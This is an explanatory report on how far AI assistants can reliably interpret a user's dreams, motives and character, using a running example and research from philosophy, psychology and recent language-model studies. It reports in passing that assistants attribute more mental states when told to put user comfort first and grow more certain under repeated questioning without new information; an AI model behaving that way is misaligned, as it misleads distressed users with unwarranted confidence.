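# Epistemic humility in AI interpretations of a person's inner life

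## What it means to interpret someone's inner life

Epistemic humility in interpreting a person's inner life means claiming no more about that person's mind than one's evidence and competence support, and showing this in what one says and how one responds to correction. Priests, psychoanalysts, fortune-tellers and friends have long told people what their dreams mean and why they behave as they do, and people have long disputed how much such advisers know. Many people now put the same questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly). *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that about 6% of conversations in a large sample sought personal guidance.

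In this report, a *reading* is an assistant's statement of what a person's dream, action or life story means or reveals, beyond what the person said. Readings differ from most of what assistants produce because often nobody can check them. A traveller who is given the wrong departure time finds out at the station, but someone who is told that a dream about a train expresses a fear of failure has no comparable way of finding out if that is wrong.

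### Four replies to one message

Suppose a user, Ruth, tells an assistant that she has put off a job application three times and has been dreaming that she misses a train. "I always give up," she adds, and asks what is going on with her. The assistant could reply at any of four levels, each going further beyond her words than the last.

| Level | A possible reply | What must be true for the reply to be right |
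|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You've put this off three times, you dream of missing a train, and you feel you always give up." | Ruth said this |
| Inference | "You sound anxious about applying." | Ruth is in this state of mind |
| Interpretation | "The train is the job. You're afraid it will leave without you." | The dream is about the application |
| Diagnosis | "This is avoidance, and it points to an anxiety disorder." | Ruth has a recognised condition |

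Even the paraphrase is not quite neutral, because it implies that the train and the application are connected and turns Ruth's flat claim about herself into a feeling. But she can compare it with what she wrote. *Doing-together with words*, a close study of one moment in a psychoanalytic session, makes a distinction here between formulation and interpretation. A *formulation* restates the client's last remark from the client's own perspective, while an interpretation presents the therapist's understanding from the therapist's. The therapist in that session tells a client who feels helpless that she has a strength she is unaware of, which challenges how she had presented herself.

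An inference attributes a state of mind to Ruth based on her words. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, measured how often assistants do this. They had language models play both user and assistant in 23,400 conversations, and trained a classifier to label each message in which the assistant attributed a mental state to the user (such as "It sounds like you have a great plan already"). The rate was much higher when the simulated user came for personal guidance than in ordinary use. Instructing the assistant to go along with the user and put the user's comfort first raised the rate by 11.1 percentage points, but instructing it to promote the user's independence also raised the rate, by 6.1 points, so flattery cannot be the whole explanation. No real people took part, and the study did not measure how someone like Ruth would take such a remark.

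When the assistant says "the train is the job", it offers Ruth a meaning that she did not express. The psychologist C. E. Hill's definition of interpretation, which applies across schools of therapy, is a remark that goes beyond what the patient has said openly or noticed, and so explains the patient's behaviour, thoughts or feelings in a new way. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 samples with 1,011 patients. In half the studies, interpretations were associated with more insight or more disclosure of emotion within the session. Results at the end of treatment were mixed, with some evidence of harm in particular situations. The reviewers relay the advice to offer an interpretation as a tentative hypothesis and then watch how the patient reacts. Outcomes like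 these measure whether an interpretation helped, which it can do without being true.

*Empathic Conjectures in Emotionally Focused Couple Therapy (EFCT)* (Fatahian‐Tehran, Chatha and Elliott, 2025) introduces a scale for how far a therapist's remark goes beyond what the client expressed. At 0 the therapist does not guess. At 1 an observer can see at once which of the client's words or gestures prompted the guess, at 2 the observer has to search for the prompt, and at 3 there may be no prompt beyond the therapist's empathic sense of the client. A remark scores 4, and counts as an interpretation, when it has no discernible basis in what the client expressed and the therapist means to tell clients something they did not know about themselves. Across ten sessions with one couple, 120 of the therapist's guesses scored 1, 60 scored 2, five scored 3 and two scored 4. The therapist also marked most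 guesses as tentative. Of the 123 clearest guesses, 109 came with a "maybe", a questioning tone or something similar, and nine of the 14 exceptions stayed very close to what the client had said. These results come from one experienced therapist in a set of training videos, but *Metadiscourse in helping strategies*, a study of online counselling in China, is consistent with them. It found that words of uncertainty were unusually frequent where counsellors interpreted, and relatively infrequent in most of their other strategies.

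A diagnosis places Ruth in a class of people. *What to take up from the patient's talk?* reports that clinicians' interpretations in psychiatric intake interviews tend to take this form, giving a general explanation in terms of symptoms from the clinician's point of view. A diagnosis goes further beyond Ruth's message than "the train is the job" does, but it is easier to check. A proper assessment could establish whether she meets the published criteria for a diagnosis, while nobody has published criteria for what her train stands for. How far an interpretation goes beyond the user's words is therefore separate from how hard it is to check, and an assistant has to keep track of both.

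### Why a correct answer may be unavailable

When Ruth put off the application for the third time, she may have feared a rejection, been tired, or not wanted the job. Presumably there is a fact about what made the difference that evening, but nobody may be able to establish it now. Ruth's memory of the evening is fallible, and the assistant has only her message. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, chose test questions in which the behaviour supported several plausible interpretations, nobody could directly verify the intention behind it, and the rival interpretations implied different next steps. Most of their cases concern other people's motives, such as those of a supervisor who has turned cold, but Ruth's postponement also fits these criteria. Such a case calls for the ordinary modesty that a detective or a doctor needs. The assistant can name the rival explanations,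 say how far the evidence favours one of them, and ask for the detail that would help to decide. If Ruth says that she applied for two other jobs the same week, fear of rejection becomes less likely.

What the dream means may be a different sort of question. The dream surely had causes, but perhaps it has no meaning apart from the readings that people give it, and then "probably" is the wrong word, because there is nothing for the reading to be probably right about. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, separates the two situations with an example about emotion labels. Five people label the feeling in a short text. Two choose "confused", two choose "disappointed" and one chooses "neutral". It may be that most people would choose "confused" and that these five votes happened to split, in which case more votes would show it. Or the whole population may be divided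 in just this way. Write $\theta_c$ for the share of the population that would choose label $c$. Whatever single label a machine gives, the share of people who would have chosen another is at least

$$e = 1 - \max_c \theta_c .$$

With shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 this comes to 0.6, and a thousand further votes would only measure the division more exactly.

The example shows that a question can lack a single answer on which observers would converge. The writer of the text may still have felt something definite, since people can also disagree about a fact they cannot see, and Inoshita limits the claim to what outsiders can recover. Whether dreams have a meaning of their own is also disputed. An assistant that does not know whether a definite answer exists should not present its interpretation as a discovery. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes treating what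 language models write about texts as "candidate readings", stating the frame of interpretation behind each and keeping its defensible rivals in view. The proposal is aimed at law, education and public argument, but it also applies here. The assistant could tell Ruth that if one takes dream images as pictures of waking worries, the train might be the job, but it might equally be the friend who moved away in spring.

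"I always give up" is partly a factual claim, and a list of things Ruth has finished would refute the "always". But it is also a piece of *self-narrative*, the story by which a person connects their past, present and expected future. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) distinguishes self-narrative from self-knowledge, which is factual information about oneself, and self-understanding, which is how one interprets that information. On Osler's account, self-narratives arise from experience and also shape how people understand it and what they do next. If Ruth accepts that she is someone who gives up, she may not open the application a fourth time, and the story will then fit her better than it did before. An assistant that agrees with her can therefore influence what she does as well as describe her.

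There is some direct evidence that people revise their view of themselves in this way. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people compared two charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and one inferred by a language model. Five preferred the model's chart, and some participants changed their understanding of themselves on the spot after reading the model's reasoning. Some of these people may not have been misled. One participant attributed her cautious survey answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle option, so the model's chart may have been more accurate in her case.

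An interpreter has to be modest about how a reading will affect the person, as well as about the evidence for it. *The Agony of Opacity*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, contrasts explaining people to themselves, which treats them as passive recipients of knowledge, with helping them interpret their own experience. Helping Ruth do this might mean asking which things she did finish, before anyone decides what sort of person she is.

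Adding "maybe" is not enough for every kind of interpretation. In "maybe you were afraid of being turned down", it expresses doubt about a fact. In "maybe the train is the job", it may only mark a suggestion. "Maybe you're someone who gives up" is hardly modest at all, because any harm would come from suggesting the idea to the person.

### Authority, humility and calibration

*Interpretive authority* is the standing to have one's reading of a mind accepted by default over rival readings. Suppose the assistant says that Ruth sounds anxious, and she answers that she is only bored by the job. Ruth holds the authority if the conversation proceeds from boredom and the assistant needs a good reason to return to anxiety. She can still be wrong. Inoshita argues that the person who has an emotion should have the final say over it, because that person has access to the relevant history and goals,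 and because wrong labels from outside can damage self-understanding.

Epistemic humility concerns how an assistant behaves, regardless of who holds the authority. An assistant shows it by telling Ruth that her three postponements fit both a fear of rejection and a lack of interest in the job, and by dropping the first idea when she supplies a fact that counts against it. *Hedging*, or merely adding words of uncertainty, is not enough. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues gave three assistants 24 ambiguous situations and judged that only 9 of the 72 replies kept the uncertainty open. Many of the others included "maybe" or "it seems" but were still built entirely around one conclusion, or gave advice that made sense only if that conclusion was true. The test was strict, a single author did the coding, and the models are now old, so the exact proportion matters less than the pattern.

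*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Suppose an assistant tells each of 100 users in Ruth's position that there is a 70% chance they will send the application by Friday. The assistant is well calibrated if about 70 of them do. Calibration can be measured only against outcomes that somebody can count, and an interpretation like "the train is the job" has none. Even when there are outcomes to count, they may not test the interpretation. A machine could reliably predict which emotion label most people would choose, but as Inoshita points out, this would not show that the feeling has one meaning. Likewise, an assistant might learn to predict which reading Ruth will accept without learning anything about her dream.

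### What is particular to assistants

A friend could also tell Ruth that the train is the job, but a friend may hesitate, change the subject or admit to having no idea. A language model can give a complete, well-worded answer to almost any question, whatever the evidence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) suggests that people are more likely to treat another person's answer as material for their own thinking, and a model's confident prose as *the* answer. Some users clearly do treat a model's answer this way. Pendse and colleagues cite a chatbot user from an earlier interview study who called the advice "pure science" and said "ChatGPT is telling me what is correct to do". They argue that acute distress makes people more willing to accept new information as fact, particularly from an apparent authority.

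Newer models can be cautious at first. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes. The first answers were mostly tentative, and under 5% used high-certainty wording. That looks much better than the result of Yuan and colleagues, but the opening prompt asked for a list of plausible explanations, which invites tentative answers. A scripted user then returned to the same episode three times, ending with a request for a clearer answer. The models' answers became more certain, although the user had added no new information about the event. The final request cannot explain the whole increase, because it produced less certainty when it came without the earlier questions. If Ruth lies awake and asks again, she might get a firmer answer only because she repeated the question.

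The assistant also has little evidence. It has only what Ruth typed, whereas her sister knows that she finished a degree while working nights and can see her face when the job comes up. In two cases from Anthropic, a model respected that limit. When one user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, the model answered that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. When another asked for an estimate of their intelligence from a piece of writing, the model declined because it had too little information. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate an improvement over earlier models, so they do not show how common such restraint is. Some assistants also keep a record across conversations, so "I always give up", typed on one bad evening, may affect replies months later.

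If Ruth's friend sees a lost opportunity in every missed train, the habit affects a few acquaintances, but an assistant with the same habit offers that reading to everyone who describes such a dream, and each of them takes it as a remark about their own life. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that when courts and medical bodies settle what an ambiguous term means, they usually follow procedures that other people can trace and contest, and that a model's answer usually lacks these safeguards. They also warn of a *monoculture*, in which different models resolve the same ambiguity in the same way. In that case, Ruth would learn very little by asking a second assistant.

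## What people know about their own minds

When Ruth tells the assistant that the job bores her and that she is not anxious about it, most listeners would believe her. Philosophers use the term *first-person authority* for the presumption that others should accept a person's sincere statements about their own mind unless there is a reason not to. What counts as a reason depends on why those statements deserve acceptance.

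### Why a person's word counts

The traditional answer, which philosophers associate with Descartes, is *privileged access*. Ruth can learn about her own mind in a way that nobody else can. She feels her headache, while her sister has to infer it from a frown. In the strongest version of this view, Ruth cannot be wrong about her present experience, and in weaker versions she is only more reliable than other people. The view suits sensations best. If Ruth says she put off the application *because* she was bored, she has to know what caused her behaviour, and people do not feel causes the way they feel headaches.

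In *Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2002) rejects the idea that people know their own minds by privately observing them. Suppose someone asks Ruth whether she believes that the application is due on Friday. She thinks about the advertisement and the date printed on it, rather than searching her mind for a belief. She answers "do I believe this?" by answering "is it true?", which Moran calls *transparency*. Her answer, an *avowal*, commits her to a view. If her sister shows her that the deadline was Wednesday, Ruth has to change her mind or defend her view. Other people can predict her conclusion but cannot draw it for her. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* summarises Moran's view that such self-knowledge is immediate, authoritative and not based on evidence about oneself.

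Moran's best-known example is a patient in psychoanalysis. The analyst's interpretations and her own behaviour convince her that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. But when she asks herself whether the parent really did abandon her, her answer is no, or she cannot say. Even if the analyst is right, she knows about her anger only as she might know about a stranger's, and cannot yet claim it as her own. An assistant that persuades Ruth she fears rejection could leave her in the same position, convinced of the fear but unable to see what there is to be afraid of.

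The two accounts support different kinds of statement.

| Ruth speaks about | For example | Support from privileged access | Support from Moran's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pain | "My head hurts" | Strongest here | None, since she does not have a headache for reasons |
| Belief | "I think it's due on Friday" | Some, though she rarely needs to look inward | Strongest here |
| Emotion | "I'm bored, not anxious" | Good for how she feels, weaker for what to call it | Good where the emotion rests on reasons, as a fear of rejection does |
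| Motive | "I put it off because I was tired" | She knows what she was thinking, but perhaps not what moved her | Good for what she now intends, weak for why she acted last week |
| Character | "I always give up" | Little, since this is a pattern over years | Only if she is resolving how to act from now on |

Some critics think Moran portrays people as more deliberate than they are. Someone may conclude that planes are safe and still be afraid of flying. *The moral development of first-person authority* (2007) argues that any account of this authority must explain why a person's word deserves acceptance by default and why the authority matters for functioning as a rational agent. It finds that the traditional approach fails to explain the second, and seeks the explanation in people's capacity to shape their own attitudes. If Ruth says she wants the job, for example, she can hold herself to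 that by opening the application.

Psychological experiments in which people introspect badly are direct evidence against privileged access. They are weaker evidence against Moran's account, because it does not treat an avowal as a report of something observed.

### How self-reports go wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

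Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by remembering how they chose. A sleepless night feels like a large effect, so people look for a large cause. Insomniacs in an earlier study tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety for their bad nights and to overlook an overheated room or a cigarette before bed.

Nisbett and Wilson are more careful than their paper's reputation suggests. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also distinguish the process behind a judgment, which may be hidden, from private content. People know what they are sensing and attending to, and they know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. By this standard, Ruth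 is more likely to be right when she says "I'm bored" than when she says "I put it off because I'm bored".

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of these trials, or about a quarter on a generous count that included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained their "choice", sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*.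 Given this effect, the fluency and confidence of an explanation are weak evidence that it is true. But the study does not show that participants were wrong about which face they liked when they first chose, and people have less to remember from a glance at two strangers than from a job application they have worried about for weeks.

Nisbett and Wilson largely did not question people's knowledge of their present experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). Most people believe that they see a wide area clearly, but someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings in a playing card from the side will find that it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can read it. Schwitzgebel also gives an example about emotion, in which his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He checks, finds no anger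 and says so, but he concedes that he is usually wrong in such cases, because she reads his face better than he reads his mind. The example cannot rule out that his face showed an anger he did not feel, and the argument is much less persuasive for a sharp pain than for a faint or mixed emotion. Still, the example shows how an outsider might know better, since his wife can see his face and he cannot.

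### What friends see better

When Ruth says "I always give up", she is making a claim about her character, and her friends have watched her for years. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 participants rate their own traits, had four friends and up to four strangers rate each participant, and compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in the laboratory. In the test of anxiety, which Vazire describes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for signs such as nervous hand movements.

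*Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Neither had an advantage on assertiveness or talkativeness, and even strangers were as good at spotting extraversion. Friends gave higher ratings than people gave themselves, but their ratings still put the participants in roughly the right order, which the self-ratings of intelligence and creativity did not. Vazire's explanation was that people are better at judging their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, and others are better at judging traits that people badly want to have or to lack.

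Vazire has since withdrawn much of the support for this pattern. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings. In hers, Vazire reports that she ran many more analyses than the 2010 paper mentioned, chose those that made the contrast most striking, and invented the explanation after seeing the results. Most of the results were not statistically significant.

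Later studies partly support these claims. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (2018), Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues gave ability tests to 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds. In the younger group, only peers judged verbal intelligence accurately, which fits the 2010 claim about intelligence. But participants and their peers both judged creativity with some accuracy, which does not fit the claim that friends know better. *Believing in one's abilities*, which looks back on this and related studies, adds that people mostly knew more than others did about how well they understood themselves and dealt with other people.

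In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, 248 people wore an audio recorder for a week and rated their own behaviour four times a day. Their ratings of their extraversion and conscientiousness tracked those of observers who listened to the recordings. The same was probably true of neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious or upset), but less clearly of agreeableness. The study treated the observers' ratings as the truth, so a participant who felt irritated but hid it well would have looked mistaken.

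These studies suggest that Ruth is better placed than her friends to judge how anxious she feels, but that their judgment of how clever she is deserves serious weight. The findings do not transfer easily to an assistant, because the friends had years of acquaintance to draw on. How well a model can infer traits from a few messages is a separate question.

### From a poor self-report to a better interpreter

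People should not necessarily believe an assistant over themselves just because they misreport their motives and the assistant sees patterns they miss.

The first premise is true in a limited form. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, so that they could calculate how much each one influenced the readers. The readers judged the applicant in four respects and said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. A separate group, who saw no file, said how such details would affect their own judgment. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

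| Judgment of the applicant | Match between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Match between readers' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly reported what influenced their judgment of intelligence, where it is common sense that grades matter. Their reports about the other three judgments were nearly useless. People therefore misreport influences on their behaviour, mainly when the real influence seems implausible.

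The observers did no better than the readers. They were right about intelligence (0.98) and about as wrong as the readers on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what causes what. A poor self-report therefore does not make an outsider's report good. Most of the influences that the psychologists expected to matter in their studies had no effect, and many that they expected not to matter did. Critics later reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. If they are right, the readers had an advantage over the observers, and there is even less reason to believe an outsider.

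Whether the second premise holds depends on what information the assistant has. A language model has learned from what people write about one another's motives, so when it has only Ruth's message, its first guess is likely to come from the same common-sense theories that people use. It might guess fear of failure, which Ruth could have thought of herself. Nisbett and Wilson suggest crediting people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers who have a general description of the situation. The same standard suits an assistant. If it would offer "fear of failure" to anyone who postponed an application, its guess isn't based on anything particular to Ruth.

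With more material, an AI might notice something a person has missed. Suppose Ruth pastes in six months of her diary, and each time she put off an application, she had just spoken to her father on the phone. She may have missed this, as Schwitzgebel missed the look on his own face. The pattern is a good reason to ask her about the calls. It does not establish that they caused the delays, because she may call her father on the same day she sets aside for applications, such as Sunday.

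Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires a comparison that neither of them makes. Imagine that Ruth and the assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her motives, and that somebody could check the answers. Both are right on 40, Ruth alone is right on 20, the assistant alone is right on 15, and both are wrong on 25. Ruth misreports her motives 40 times, and the assistant corrects 15 of her errors, so both premises hold. But the two disagree on 35 questions, and Ruth is right on 20 of those. If $s$ is the share of questions that Ruth gets right and $a$ the share that the assistant gets right, the assistant is the better bet in a disagreement only if

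$$a > s .$$

Research on introspection shows that $s$ is well below 1 for some questions, but it does not measure $a$. If Ruth came to agree with the assistant's view, we still could not infer $a$ from her agreement, because people readily accept false descriptions of themselves.

On Moran's account, this comparison is not enough for some statements. If Ruth says she does want the job, the assistant can point to three postponements as evidence against what she says. But it cannot decide for her whether she wants the job, and she may be deciding that as she speaks.

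### Discounting someone's word

Overriding Ruth without good grounds may wrong her as well as mislead her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition. Fricker argues that he wrongs Marge as someone capable of knowing things.

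Marge was talking about someone else's crime. When people talk about themselves, the corresponding wrong is to discount what they say about their own minds without good reason. Suppose two users write that a job bores them and that they are not anxious, and one of them has mentioned a past psychiatric diagnosis. If the assistant believes the other user but treats this one's statement as denial, although the diagnosis has no bearing on boredom, it repeats a prejudice that patients have long faced from other people. Whether a language model can itself wrong anyone is open to dispute, but the company that deploys it can be held responsible for the pattern.

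Fricker does not count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice, so an assistant that mistakes Ruth's "I'm bored" for a joke does her no such injustice. An interpreter who takes every "no" as a sign of resistance is a harder case. Such an interpreter need not be prejudiced against any group, but nothing Ruth says can count against the reading, so the interpreter gives her word no weight.

Doubting someone is not unjust in itself. If Ruth wrote earlier that her hands shake whenever she opens the form, the assistant has a reason to ask whether boredom is the full explanation, and it can tell her that reason.

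### How language models handle "I believe"

An assistant can give weight to what users say about their minds only if it keeps track of what they said. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested a minimal version of this ability in 15 models. The user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, the models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to a third person.

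A 2025 journal version extended the test to 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are now old. Changing the question to "Do I *really* believe that X?" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. That drop is partly defensible, since people who ask whether they really believe something are often in doubt about it.

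Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause in 10 open-weight models, using 18 ways of stating a belief. For "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember", while for "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher on false claims. In about 43% of the written reasoning sampled, the model was mainly checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, the answers that followed such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models can mostly do the task, but they tend to judge whether the claim is true instead. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed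 models or longer conversations.

According to Moran's idea of transparency, Ruth can properly answer "Do I believe it's due on Friday?" by considering whether it is due on Friday, because the belief is hers to form. A model that answers a question about her belief in the same way substitutes its own conclusion about the due date for what she believes.

The statements in these tests cover subjects such as history and medicine, where a model can compare the user's claim with what it has learned. It has no such knowledge of whether Ruth is bored, so the results do not show that it would reject what she says about that. They apply more directly to her claim "I always give up". An assistant may dispute the "always", but it should still recognize that Ruth believes it.

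Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models understand what speakers commit themselves to when they assert something. In a puzzle known as Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The researchers gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences of this form covering 200 claims. Nearly all the models judged them to make less sense than ordinary sentences and more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering.

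The models seemed to reach their answers without reasoning about the speaker. When asked what someone who has evidence of rain but does not believe it is raining would say, they answered that this person would deny that it is raining. But when asked separately who might say the paradoxical sentence, they included the same person. In some models, more than 89% of the reasoning mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

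People do sometimes mean such sentences. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a visitor to a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and still expects the floor to give way. Similarly, Ruth might say, "I'm qualified for this job, but I don't believe it." An assistant that treated this as a contradiction, or tried to prove that she is qualified, would miss her point that she still doubts her qualifications despite the evidence.

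## Why a user's agreement does not confirm a reading

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she keeps putting off the application because she is afraid of being turned down, and she answers, "Yes, that's exactly it." Her *assent*, meaning her acceptance of a reading as true of her, tells the assistant very little if she would have said the same about several other readings, including wrong ones. It still seems to confirm the reading, because she knows more about her life than the assistant does and had the chance to object. Psychoanalysts and their critics argued for much of the twentieth century about whether assent confirms a reading, because an analyst also offers readings that nobody can check directly and then listens for the patient's answer.

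### Freud on the patient's "yes" and "no"

In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), which Lewkowicz, Bokanowski and Pragier reprint in *On Freud's Constructions in Analysis*, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, discussed a well-known scientist's accusation that analysts played "heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. The charge was that analysts took a patient's agreement to mean an interpretation was right, but still held to the interpretation when the patient disagreed, attributing the disagreement to *resistance*, a defence against an unwelcome truth.

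Freud was mainly concerned with constructions, his term for accounts of a whole period of childhood that the patient has forgotten. An interpretation deals with a single item, such as a slip of the tongue. In his example of a construction, the analyst tells a patient that he believed he had his mother to himself until a new baby disillusioned him, and that she was never again devoted to him alone. The analyst assembles a construction from dreams, associations and behaviour, much as an archaeologist works out where columns stood from hollows in the floor.

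Freud denied the charge. He gave a plain "yes" no value by itself, because the patient may mean little by it or may agree in order to keep something else hidden. It counts only if the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. He gave a "no" even less value. Occasionally it is legitimate dissent, but far more often, he thought, the patient is resisting, or is objecting because the construction leaves out part of the truth. He trusted indirect signs, such as the remark "I didn't ever think that", or a new association that resembles the content of the construction. *Constructions in Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry on the paper, mentions another sign, that a correct construction makes the patient's condition worse.

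Freud was right that a bare "yes" is weak evidence, and right to look for something the patient adds. His other signs are less convincing. People say "I never thought of that" about ideas that are new to them, whether or not the ideas are true. And if an analyst takes a patient getting worse as a sign that the construction was correct, and a patient recovering as a sign that the treatment works, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against either.

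Much of Freud's confidence came from his belief that a wrong construction has no effect on the patient, who says neither "yes" nor "no", and that the analyst can correct the mistake later. Gagnon (1967) describes this as a common view among analysts, who felt that only an accurate construction brings up more repressed material. Freud also said he had never led a patient astray by *suggestion*, meaning persuading the patient to accept something only because the analyst believed it.

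Freud's own career gives some reason to doubt the kind of confirmation he recommended in 1937, in which a patient produces detailed memories. Robinson (1993), in *Freud and his Critics*, quotes Freud's later account of his early practice, when most of his patients produced scenes in which an adult had sexually abused them as children. Freud believed them at first, then decided that the scenes had never taken place and were fantasies his patients had made up "or which I myself had perhaps forced on them", though he added that he did not think he had forced them. Robinson, who defends Freud against his modern critics, points out that this account overstates what Freud thought at the time by treating all the stories as false. Some of these patients may well have been describing real abuse. Whatever the truth in each case, Freud had once accepted their detailed memories as proof and later rejected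 them.

### Whether a cure confirms an interpretation

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the patient's answer much more weight than Freud did. As Von Eckardt (1983) explains in *Adolf Grünbaum*, Habermas thought an interpretation holds only if patients recognise themselves in it. He took a patient's acceptance as sufficient, but he did not take a refusal as a refutation, because the patient's resistance might be too strong. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum replied that Habermas had assumed the patient had this authority when describing how analysts test interpretations, without arguing for it, and that Freud had not shared the view. Freud thought an analyst could justify a construction from everything the patient had said and done, even if the patient denied it.

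In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), Grünbaum reconstructed an argument from Freud's writings that does not depend on the patient's agreement. He named it the *Tally Argument*, after Freud's remark that treatment succeeds only if the ideas the patient receives "tally with what is real in him". It runs as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis.
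2. Only such insight can cure a neurosis.
3. Psychoanalysis has cured some patients.
4. Therefore, the insight that those patients gained from their analysts was correct.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it would answer the worry about suggestion. A doctor might talk a patient into a false belief, but that belief would not cure the patient. People can easily reason about an assistant in the same way. If Ruth sends the application the day after the assistant tells her she fears rejection, she may conclude that the reading was right because it worked.

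Grünbaum attacked the second premise. Some people recover from a neurosis without treatment, and others recover in therapies that do not aim at insight into repressed causes. According to Von Eckardt, he read the outcome research of the 1970s as showing that many kinds of psychotherapy work better than no treatment, and that either none works better than the others or behavioural treatment works best. Even if analysis did work better than no treatment, it might be what Grünbaum called an *inadvertent placebo*. In that case, analyst and patient both credit insight with the cure, but the patient gets better for some other reason, such as expecting to. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes this as the classic charge against Freudian theory. If something other than insight can explain the treatment's success, that success does not support the diagnosis.

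Without the second premise, cures give no support to interpretations, and the objection from suggestion returns. A patient may notice what interests the analyst and unintentionally supply more of it, including agreement, memories and even dreams, which the analyst then counts as independent support. Grünbaum concluded that such data are nearly useless as support for Freud's main hypotheses and wanted researchers to test those hypotheses outside the consulting room. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, so if he was right, paranoia should become rarer as the taboo weakens.

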